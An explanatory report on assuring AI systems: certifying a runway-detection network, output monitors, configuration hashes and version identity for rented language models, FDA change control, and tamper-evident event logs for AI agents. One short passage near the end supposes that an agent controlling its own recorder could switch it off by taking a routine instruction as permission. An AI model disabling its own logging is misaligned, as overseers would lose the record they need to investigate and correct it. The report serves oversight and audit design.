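| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft, consultation closed in August 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Draft rules, comments closed in March 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft standard, due on 31 December 2026 |
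| FAA roadmap, Version I (2024) | Published strategy, not a rule |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, EASA's first step towards binding requirements. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

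The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, which each body numbers separately, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. In August 2025, the two bodies were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, but the standard has taken longer than planned. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of the end of December.

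The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects first. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles and plans but no detailed certification rules. It also sets no dates for AI milestones (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). When an applicant proposes something new, the FAA negotiates an "issue paper" that records how the applicant will show compliance.

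Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has agreed one such paper with Collins Aerospace for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results against the requirements. The software is level D, so DO-178C would not have required code tracing or structural coverage even for a conventional program. The network also replaces a slower algorithm, so engineers can calculate what the answer should be for any input, which they can't do for a photograph of a runway.

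### Auditing a runway network

Runway detection is a harder case. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate four runway keypoints in 224-by-224-pixel images. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. For a typical approach and camera, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

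Suppose the requirement is that the network shall place every corner within two pixels on at least 99 per cent of images in its ODD. (This requirement and the test results below are invented.) An auditor could start from it and check several links that either hold or don't:

- Each limit in the ODD matches a limit in the landing system's operating manual.
- Every image has a recorded source, and every label a recorded method.
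- No runway appears in both the training set and the test set.
- The test set contains the required number of images for each combination of distance, visibility and light.
- The training record identifies the data, program and settings that produced the weights.
- The converted model gives the same corners as the original, within a stated tolerance, on a stored set of images.

In practice, the auditor might not get far with the first few. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a public dataset of runway images, observes that studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe the dataset's design or the operational design domain (ODD) in detail.

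The 99 per cent remains a statistical claim. By the same calculation as for the stop command, 3,000 test images with no error larger than two pixels would put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. But if those images are spread evenly over 24 combinations of distance, visibility and light, each combination has only 125, and the upper limit on the failure rate for any one of them is about 2.4 per cent. The network's failure rate in low sun at long range could therefore be well above 0.1 per cent.

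The images are also unlikely to be independent. Those from one approach share the same runway and weather, so a network that misplaces a corner in one image will probably do so in the next. The dataset that Valentin and colleagues used comes from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery, and the links can't show whether results on such images carry over to a camera on an aircraft.

Better statistics can make the claim more precise. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies a method that adds a margin to each box the network draws around a runway. In a simple version, engineers measure the network's errors on 999 images it was not trained on, sort them from smallest to largest and use the 990th as the margin. The enlarged box will then contain the runway in at least 99 per cent of new cases on average, as long as these come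 from the same distribution as the 999 images. The guarantee is only for the average, so it could hold even if the network regularly fails at one airport.

Formal verification can provide proofs instead of statistics. Researchers have used it to show that networks that locate points on a runway give stable outputs under limited changes to the input. Such a proof covers variations around particular images but does not show whether those images were the right ones to use.

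### Whether links to data can replace links to code

The main objection is that tracing to data is weaker than tracing to code, as the maintenance switch shows. Coverage analysis found a behaviour that no requirement called for, and the team removed it by deleting a branch. A runway network could also learn an unwanted behaviour, such as using a road to locate the runway if most of the training airports have one along the left side. Every image would still be traceable to a source, every label to a method, and the weights to a complete training record, but querying those links would not reveal that the network relies on the road. Even if somebody suspected it, they could not remove the behaviour by deleting a branch, because each training image affects many weights slightly.

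*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports a related criticism, that some of EASA's objectives can only be verified empirically and others cannot be verified at all. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also calls "black box" systems unsuitable for uses such as aircraft systems and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions.

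Valentin and colleagues looked for such behaviour directly. They broke down their network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns and sorted them into "content" patterns, which behaved the same way across the four image sources, and "style" patterns, which varied with features such as colour and haze. The network's final step relied almost entirely on content patterns, which is some evidence that it had learned about runways rather than the quirks of one simulator. But a road that appeared in all four sources could also count as content under this test. The researchers describe their checks as necessary conditions and say that a full account of how such a network works is not yet possible.

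Regulators accept much of the objection. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, as developers do for conventional systems. The FAA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, worries instead that the committee drafting the standard concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

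The FAA is right that a well-documented process can produce a bad model. However, measuring the finished model is a form of testing, and DO-178C treats testing as only one part of verification because testing can't show the absence of errors. An applicant would need evidence from both the process and the finished model, and even that would not reliably reveal the road.

Regulators have therefore limited the harm a failure can cause. EASA will at first accept learned components only at levels C and D, or only at D if the model learned from unlabelled data. The first issue of the joint standard also goes no higher than level C. Both exclude models that continue to learn in service. Restricting learned components to the lower levels also narrows the gap in the evidence, because DO-178C requires only statement coverage at level C and no structural coverage at level D.

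Monitors are another part of the reply. One can check whether the camera image lies within the ODD, and another whether the output is plausible. For example, the four corners must form a shape that a runway of known size could have in a photograph. An engineer can write this check as ordinary code and trace every line under DO-178C. The check would catch a single misplaced corner, but probably not a network that had marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. A comparison with satellite positioning might catch that error.

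Valentin and colleagues add a monitor inside the network to reject an image if too few of the expected patterns appear. In their trial, the monitor correctly ranked a random pair of images, one acceptable and one not, 96 per cent of the time. However, they built the trial set artificially. A certifier would also need to know how many unacceptable images the monitor misses at the setting used in flight. The monitor is trained on data, so any claim about its reliability is also statistical.

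When a monitor rejects an image, the aircraft needs a fallback, such as a radio landing aid or a pilot who can see the runway and abandon the approach. This works well if the camera is an extra source of information, but less well in fog at an airport without a radio aid, where a camera system would be most useful. If the crew had nothing else to rely on there, an undetected error could destroy the aircraft, so the landing function would be level A. Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard yet offers a route to approval for a learned component at that level.

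## Proving that the tested version is the one in use: medical devices and AI platforms

A test result is evidence about the version tested. If a runway network passes on 3,000 images and the airline then loads one with different weights, the result doesn't apply to the new network. Aviation regulators limit this problem by excluding models that keep learning in service. Makers of medical software and AI services update their products more often, so somebody has to check that the version in use is the one that passed.

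For an AI system, "version" has to cover the whole system configuration, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, retrieved data and settings that together determine how the deployed system behaves.

### Version labels and hashes

People usually identify a version by a label, such as "3.0" or "latest". This is a nominal identity, and it stays accurate only if somebody changes the label whenever the product changes. A content-addressed identity is calculated from the product's contents. Engineers typically calculate it with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and the chance that two different files share a hash by accident is negligible.

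Suppose a hospital uses "Discharge Assistant 3.0" to draft instructions for patients going home. (The assistant and its hashes are invented.) One file contains the assistant's own instructions, tools and settings, the leaflets it can quote, and the name of its language model, which the hospital rents from an outside provider.

| Date | Event | Label | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Clinicians evaluate the assistant on 400 past cases. | 3.0 | a41f… |
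| 9 April | An employee deletes the instruction to list drug interactions. | 3.0 | 7c08… |
| 20 May | The provider assigns the name "med-latest" to a newer model. | 3.0 | 7c08… |

Anyone relying on the label in June would conclude that the March evaluation still applies. The hash shows the April change but not the May change, because the file contains the model's name but not the model itself. To detect the May change, the hospital would need a hash of the model's weights, which only the provider can compute.

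The hospital must also decide what the hash covers. The test system and the live system use different databases, so their hashes would never match if they included the database address. Azarang divides a configuration into parts that must match, such as the code, instructions and model names, and parts that may differ between environments. An auditor could dispute where a setting belongs. For example, a time limit on searches could be classed as an environment setting, but a shorter limit could make the assistant miss a leaflet.

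Correcting a spelling mistake and deleting a safety instruction both produce a new hash, so somebody still has to decide whether a change matters and which tests to repeat. Medical device makers have long experience with that decision.

### How medical-device makers control changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA generally requires another application for later changes, so the maker needs an exact record of them.

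IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical-device software, makes such records routine. The maker divides its software into items, lists the version of each item in a release, and approves every change before making it. For an item from another supplier, the list gives the title, supplier and a unique designation. The record of a system test must include the software version, the date and the tester, according to *Traceability Requirements*, the documentation for jamb, a tool for managing such records. An auditor can therefore read the version number on a hospital's machine, look up the items in that release, and check that the test records match.

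The tool also hashes the requirements. When the text of a requirement changes, the tool marks every linked item as suspect until somebody confirms the link, whether or not that person has read the new text.

Another standard, ISO 14971, helps the maker work out which tests a change affects. It requires links from each hazard to the measures that control the risk, and from each measure to evidence that it is in place and works. For software that flags suspected bleeding on head scans, one hazard is a missed bleed, which could happen if part of a scan fails to arrive. As a control, the software rejects incomplete scans, and testers verify this by sending it 40 of them. If a programmer later rewrites the item that reads scans, the links show that testers have to repeat this test.

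These links help less when somebody retrains the model. Retraining can change any of its outputs, so the maker has to repeat every test that involves the model.

Since 2 February 2026, US device makers have kept their records under the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), which incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, into the agency's regulation. The former design history file is now the design and development file, according to Scilife's *Design History File*, and it contains or references the evidence that the maker designed the device as required. A separate medical device file holds the current specifications and procedures. An inspector can compare the two files to see whether the maker tested what it now sells.

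Under the same regulation, inspectors may read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which were previously exempt from inspection, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page. If a device maker has audited the provider of a language model it rents, the FDA can therefore ask for the audit report.

Most devices also carry a unique device identifier. One part identifies the company and the version or model, and another can give a lot or serial number. For software that customers download, the second part must give the version number. Hospitals and regulators can use the identifier to connect an injury report or a recall to a particular version. The identity is nominal, since the company assigns it and decides how much devices can differ and still count as the same model, but an inspector can examine the associated change records.

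### Changes that a regulator authorises in advance

Applying again for every change is slow for a maker that retrains its model every few months. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again.

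An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires a protocol for future changes that includes metrics, acceptance criteria and analysis methods.

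Full plans are usually confidential. An invented one for the head-scan software might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on scans from two more brands of scanner. The purpose and patient group stay the same. |
| Method | Test the new model on 1,000 scans that the developers have never used, 400 of them with bleeding. Release it only if it finds at least 372 of the 400 bleeds and raises no more than 60 false alarms on the other 600 scans. |
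| Impact | More false alarms could delay urgent cases. The limit of 60 controls this risk. |

A model that finds 371 bleeds fails, and a change that makes the software detect skull fractures falls outside the plan. The fixed minimum is important because, if the plan allowed each model to be one percentage point worse than its predecessor, five updates could lower the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent without breaking any rule. The maker also needs fresh scans for each update, because developers who reuse the same 1,000 scans will gradually learn which models do well on them.

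Hospitals may run different versions of the same authorised device. The FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals.

The FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their life cycle is still a draft, published in January 2025. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It was in the second tier of the FDA's list for the previous year.

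The revision of IEC 62304 is further away, and the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, expects that it may not be published until 2029. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. A first draft of the new edition drew almost 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the committee was preparing a second draft. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a July working draft puts AI guidance in an annex with no new mandatory requirements.

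A change control plan covers changes that the device maker decides to make, but in the discharge example an outside provider replaced the model. In August 2026 the FDA invited comments on such cases in a discussion paper on generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. In the paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to a provider's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling these updates range from internal documentation to prior authorisation by the FDA.

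The paper also suggests that providers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, which device makers could cite with permission. This would help makers who have limited access to information about a model and its versions, a problem that Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies another gap. Under the new quality regulation, a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative system's performance may drift without any discrete change.

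### What software platforms record by default

Most AI systems are not medical devices, and their operators rely heavily on what their software platforms record automatically. Azarang describes a release process that approved an AI system based on 14 test records, all with an empty identity field. The only remaining identifier was for a server slot and was the same for two different releases. The operators fixed the fault within a week, but the process's own checks had not detected it.

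Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms to find out what they record. Twenty of them, including GitHub Actions and Jenkins, build, test and release software. The other 27, including Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face and the developer platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic, host models or agents. Azarang graded each platform on four kinds of record, giving 188 grades. A record counts as "default" if the platform makes it whenever somebody uses the relevant function, "opt-in" if the customer has to enable a separate feature, and "absent" if the documentation does not describe it.

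| Record made by default | 20 release platforms | 27 model and agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of the release | 0 | 11 |
| Content-addressed identity of the whole configuration | 0 | 0 |

By default, no platform recorded an identifier computed from the contents of the whole configuration. Only two offered a partial one as an option. However, 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms gave all or most of the configuration a fixed version label.

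The hospital's May problem could still happen with some of these labels. On Google's Vertex AI, a saved version of an agent can't change, but it contains only the addresses of files, not their contents. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can change which model answers without changing the deployment's identity. Ollama, a tool for running models, comes closer to a full hash, which covers the weights, system instructions and parameters but not the serving configuration.

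Approval records are more common on release platforms. Google's Cloud Build, for example, stores the approver, time, decision and comment. Fourteen of the model and agent platforms have no approval record, usually because deploying the system is the only step. One platform keeps only the name of the last person to edit the entry, who may not be the person who authorised the release.

The order of events matters too, because a manager who approves a release on Monday can't have relied on the result of a test that finishes on Tuesday. Many platforms store both the approval time and the test's finish time, but Azarang found none that compares them.

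The finding about whole configurations is fairly secure as a finding about documentation. Azarang had every platform graded twice, the second time without access to the first grades. The two gradings agreed on this question for 43 of the 47 platforms. For the other four, the first grade was more favorable to the platform, which counted against the paper's conclusion. No platform was credited with a default record in both gradings.

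Azarang acknowledges several limits. A single author settled the disagreements, and an AI model, Claude, assisted with both rounds of grading. Documentation can overstate what a platform does, so the 16 version labels are an upper bound. A platform could also keep a record that its documentation does not mention. The results will date quickly. OpenAI had scheduled its stored, versioned instructions to close on 30 November 2026, while Anthropic was introducing versions that cover an agent's model, instructions, tools and skills. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

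### Whether projects publish the evidence they promise

Azarang's second study examined 30 public GitHub repositories. Fifteen had adopted tools that produce attestations, which are signed statements linking the hash of a released file to the process that built it. The other 15 were popular projects with frequent releases.

Of the 15 adopters, five published a complete chain that any outsider could check. Two published files with hashes but no attestation that Azarang could find. Azarang could not judge the remaining eight. Seven of these publish only source code on GitHub and distribute the finished software through other sites, which Azarang did not examine.

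The success rate is therefore five out of 15, or five out of seven if only the projects an outsider could check are counted. Azarang reports both rates and discloses that the rule for leaving source-only projects undecided was a correction after the grading. The two gradings of published evidence agreed for only 19 of the 30 repositories, but the same five succeeded in both.

The repositories release ordinary software files, so the study can't show how often operators of AI agents could prove which configuration they run. But its results suggest that an attestation requirement should specify where the auditor will find the attestation. Otherwise a project could meet the requirement by publishing its attestation on a site that the auditor never visits.

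### What model providers let outsiders check

The hospital's provider knows which model it served in May. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) investigated whether customers and other outsiders can find this out. They examined nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and seven services that host models. They used public documentation, terms of service and standard access to the models.

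All nine companies provide dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. But none lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic was the only company to name the exact version it had evaluated. But some of its results are the highest scores from several internal versions, so they don't all belong to the released model.

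The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while DeepSeek moved it through ten documented releases. Customers could learn of these changes from the release notes, but a program that used the name would have switched models automatically. An evaluation of a model on one service also may not describe its behaviour on another. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

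Better identification is technically possible. The model host Replicate identifies each deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the version they tested. This does not contradict Azarang's survey, which includes Replicate, because the hash of a hosted model does not necessarily cover the instructions and tools that a customer adds.

One person scored the companies, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study covers only what the companies disclose, and some may keep complete internal records. It found that outsiders can't check whether the model a company serves is the one it evaluated, but it did not find that companies serve models they haven't evaluated.

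### Whether version labels are good enough

A sceptic could reply that version labels are enough in practice. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) defines versioning partly as a guarantee that a model will not change under a fixed version number. If the provider keeps that promise, a dated name identifies the model as well as a hash does. The hospital could have prevented the change in May by requesting a dated version instead of "med-latest". It would also have to trust the provider to report the right hash, just as it trusts the version label.

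These points are sound for the model itself, but a provider can also change filters, routing and hidden instructions, which a model's version number may not cover. People also forget to update labels. Azarang cites a study of the largest public collection of models, in which about 41 per cent of changes to model weights appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. Medical devices rely on labels too, but an FDA inspector can demand the records behind them. A hospital renting a language model usually has no such right unless its contract includes one.

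A dated version label from a reputable provider is probably enough evidence for an assistant that drafts routine letters. It is weaker evidence after a patient has come to harm, when the provider may have an interest in claiming that nothing changed. The provider could deposit the hash of the evaluated model with an independent auditor. After an incident, the auditor could compute the hash of the running model on the provider's premises and compare the two.

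The hospital can also check from outside the system whether it has changed by rerunning fixed cases, as the helicopter team does every week. If an update alters one answer in 50, a set of 300 cases has a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing it. If it alters one answer in 1,000, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. These figures assume that the cases are typical of use and that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. For a model whose answers vary at random, the hospital would have to run each case several times and compare the patterns of answers.

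Such checks can prove that something changed but not that everything stayed the same. Contracts may also discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that explicitly restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. These clauses are probably not aimed at a hospital checking its own assistant, but the hospital would be wise to get permission in its contract.

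### When ordinary software records are enough

Azarang concedes that conventional software provenance is sufficient for some AI systems. If the model is fixed, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools don't change and the system retrieves no outside data while running, a hash of the source identifies the whole configuration.

The hospital could build its assistant this way. It would download a model with public weights, run it on its own computers, and store the weights' hash and the leaflets with the code. It could then adopt two requirements:

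- "At start-up and every hour afterwards, the assistant shall compute the hash of its configuration, including the model's weights, and shall stop if the hash is not on the approved list." To verify this, testers alter one character of the instructions, one tool, one setting, one leaflet and one weight in turn. The assistant has to stop within an hour each time.
- "Every hash on the approved list shall link to a test report for the same hash, completed before the approval." An auditor can verify this by inspecting the list and comparing the times.

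The drawback is that correcting a leaflet produces a new hash, which requires a new test report. A hospital that corrects leaflets every week would need a short set of tests for these changes and a rule for when the full evaluation is necessary. If the hospital keeps the rented model, it can still apply both requirements to everything except the weights. It would have to rely on a dated model name, the contract and the fixed cases to detect whether the provider has changed the model.

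## Event logs: what a system must record and how to test the recording

The hospital needs an event log to show what its discharge assistant wrote for a particular patient. A configuration hash can show only which version was running on a given afternoon. Aviation has decades of experience with event logs.

### The flight data recorder

Large jets flown by US airlines carry a recorder that runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, a US federal rule published online in the eCFR, requires aircraft built after 19 August 2002 to record at least 88 parameters, including airspeed and the force the pilots apply to the rudder pedals.

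An appendix specifies how to record each one. These examples come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012):

| Parameter | Range | Accuracy | Sampling interval | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0 to 360° | ±2° | 1 second | 0.5° |
| Pitch | ±75° | ±2° | 0.25 seconds on newer aircraft | 0.5° |
| Outside air temperature | −50 to +90 °C | ±2 °C | 2 seconds | 0.3 °C |
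| Autopilot | On or off | Not applicable | 1 second | Not applicable |

The recorder must meet these figures even when a value is changing at its maximum rate, and the timing of all the data must align to within one second. An engineer can set the heading to 90 degrees and check that the recording shows between 88 and 92.

The recorded signal must also be close to the original. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) prohibits airlines from filtering certain sensor signals before recording them, unless they can show that the original data can be accurately reconstructed. Smoothing a signal could hide a brief, sharp movement that an investigator needs to see.

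Airlines keep flight recorder data from the last 25 hours of operation. After an accident, they must remove the recorder and preserve the data for at least 60 days. They also have to keep the documentation for converting the stored numbers into feet, degrees and knots.

The recorder then has to survive the crash. EUROCAE's standard ED-112A sets the tests, which Curtiss-Wright's *How do Flight Recorders Survive Aircraft Accidents?*, a manufacturer's guide, lists in detail:

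| Hazard | Test |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | 500 pounds dropped from 10 feet, with a quarter-inch contact point |
| Crushing | 5,000 pounds for five minutes on each axis |
| Fire | 1,100 °C for one hour, and 260 °C for ten hours |
| Deep water | The pressure at 20,000 feet for 30 days |

Flight recorders that pass their tests can still fail in a real crash. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Black box flight recorders* notes that accidents sometimes destroy them.

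A recorder can also malfunction without anyone noticing, since the crew doesn't need it to fly. The FAA's *AC 20-141B* (2010) recommends that crews look for fault indications before the first flight of each day, and that technicians download the data at least every 18 months and check that the values are reasonable. It also recommends testing any sensor that serves only the recorder. The FAA's example is a sensor on the linkage that moves an aileron. A mechanic adjusting the aileron could shift the sensor, and nothing in the cockpit would look wrong.

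The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance *GM2 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(b) Handling of flight recorder recordings* stresses that checking whether a recorder works is different from inspecting what it recorded. Azarang's 14 test records with an empty identity field showed that software has the same problem.

Inspectors can test all this because regulators fixed the list of parameters in advance. The inspectors only have to check whether each one is present, accurate and readable.

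### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, gives three purposes for these logs:

- detecting risks and substantial modifications to the system;
- helping the provider, the company responsible for the system, to monitor it after release;
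- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation.

For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events to log or give figures for accuracy or sampling. So a provider of recruitment software has to decide whether to log every ranking or only those a recruiter changed.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. These systems must at least record:

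- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result, as Article 14 requires.

This list is similar to what a flight recorder stores. A tester could run 40 photographs through the system and check that the log contains the photograph that led to each match. But the minimum covers only inputs that led to a match, so a log that meets it might not show that the system had missed somebody. The minimum also omits a similarity score, which an investigator would need to tell a near-certain match from a marginal one.

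Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, as ISMS.online, a seller of compliance software, points out. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If a cloud company holds the only copy, the provider and the deployer may each think the other is responsible for it.

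Six months is much longer than 25 hours because harm from an AI system can take months to notice, while an aircraft crash is obvious at once. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a scenario in which a hospital group uses a language model to draft visit notes. Several months later, its safety office notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up after abnormal test results came late. If the group had deleted its logs after six months, those for the earliest cases might already be gone.

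A provider may also be unable to record everything relevant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment systems built on another company's model. The provider of such a system is responsible for complying with the Act, but may lack the technical information to show that it does. It can log what it sends to the model and what comes back, but not a filter that the model's owner applies in between.

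None of these duties apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit assessment, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market until somebody significantly changes their design.

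### The draft standard on AI logging

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. Once the EU officially cites EN 18229-1, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

The public draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for logging under three headings. The examples here apply them to recruitment software:

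| Source of the trigger | Triggers in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes | A recruiter asks for a shortlist and receives 20 names. |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain, model drift | The share of women on shortlists falls below a set level. |
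| Human oversight | Interventions and audits | A recruiter restores a candidate whom the software had rejected. |

The wording of the draft matters more for testing, because some clauses say only "should" and many of the "shall" clauses carry conditions.

| Subject | Verb | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying security and privacy requirements | Shall | None |
| Representing events accurately | Shall | None |
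| Choosing which events to log | Shall | On the basis of risk |
| Linking related events and entries | Shall | If necessary to manage risk, relevant to the purpose and technically feasible |
| How often to log inputs and outputs | Shall | Technically feasible, and often enough to manage risk |
| Putting a timestamp on entries | Should | None |
| Accuracy of timestamps | Shall | "As appropriate" for the event and the system's purpose |
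| Keeping entries in the order of events | Should | Where technically feasible |

A tester can't easily test a requirement that says "as appropriate", a phrase NASA lists as unverifiable. However, the draft also requires the provider's technical documentation to explain and justify, where applicable, how it decides which events are relevant, which to log, and how accurate the timestamps are. A tester can then check the system against that documentation. But because the provider chooses which events it will be tested on, two companies selling similar recruitment software could record quite different events and both conform.

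The draft separates required from recommended information. In its summary of what logs must contain, VDE lists:

- details of errors, such as codes, messages and severity;
- how the system handled them, including retries, fallbacks and recovery steps;
- timestamps, the components involved and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

Much of this suits conventional software better than AI. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's records may produce no error code, because the command itself succeeded. To find the mistake, an investigator would depend on the log entries for the user's request and its outcome.

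VDE reports that the organisation's rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may access logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final in June 2026. The international text was a final draft, and the European one was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. A catalogue entry for that version gives its publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

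#### A narrower rule for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can stay in lane without the driver steering, is closer to the flight-recorder model. It lists the events the car must record, including when the driver activates the system, when and why the system switches off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each record needs a date and a time accurate to within one second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version in use.

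The list can be short because the record mainly has to show whether the person or the system was driving, not why the car failed to detect a lorry. An AI agent that handles email, databases and payments could cause many kinds of harm, so a list that is enough to investigate one kind may be useless for another.

### A log entry for an AI agent

The invented entry below concerns the deleted customer records. The agent can reach the database only through a gateway, a separate program that checks each command and writes the log.

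| Field | Sample value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 | Reveals gaps and fixes the order |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:07.412 UTC | Allows comparison with other records |
| Recorder | Gateway 2 | Identifies the program that wrote the entry |
| Actor | Records agent, session 9e1 | Identifies the agent |
| Acting for | Support employee, account 5521 | Supports attribution |
| Instruction | Hash 3bd0… | Links to the full text in a restricted store |
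| Configuration | Hash c93b… | Links to the tested version |
| Action | Delete 14 rows for customer 80417 | Records what the agent tried to do |
| Permission | Allowed by rule 12 without human approval | Shows which safeguard applied |
| Previous entry's hash | 51d2… | Reveals tampering |
| This entry's hash | e80a… | Reveals tampering |

The gateway stores this entry before it passes the command to the database, and adds another when the database replies. If the power fails in between, an investigator will find an attempt without a result and know to check the database.

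The recorder has to be outside the control of the system it records. An agent that controlled its own recorder could switch it off, for instance if it took a routine instruction as permission.

Several fields follow the common format that *Audit Trails* proposes. The format also has entries for human decisions. When a manager approves a deployment, waives a control or attests to something, the log stores the manager's name, the reasons and any limits on the decision. A company can then add rules that a program can check, such as one requiring approval before every deployment.

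#### How a hash chain reveals tampering

The two hashes in the sample entry form part of a chain. The proof-of-concept software for *Audit Trails* calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody later changes "14 rows" to "4 rows", the stored hash no longer matches the contents. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

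Replaying a hash chain without further protection cannot confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, although the paper states that it does. If somebody deletes the last ten entries, every hash in the shorter chain is still correct. An intruder with full access could also change an old entry and recalculate all the later hashes, because the formula is public.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain whose latest hash an outsider also holds |
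|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Delete the most recent entries | Missed | Detected |
| Edit an entry and recalculate later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Never record the event | Missed | Missed |

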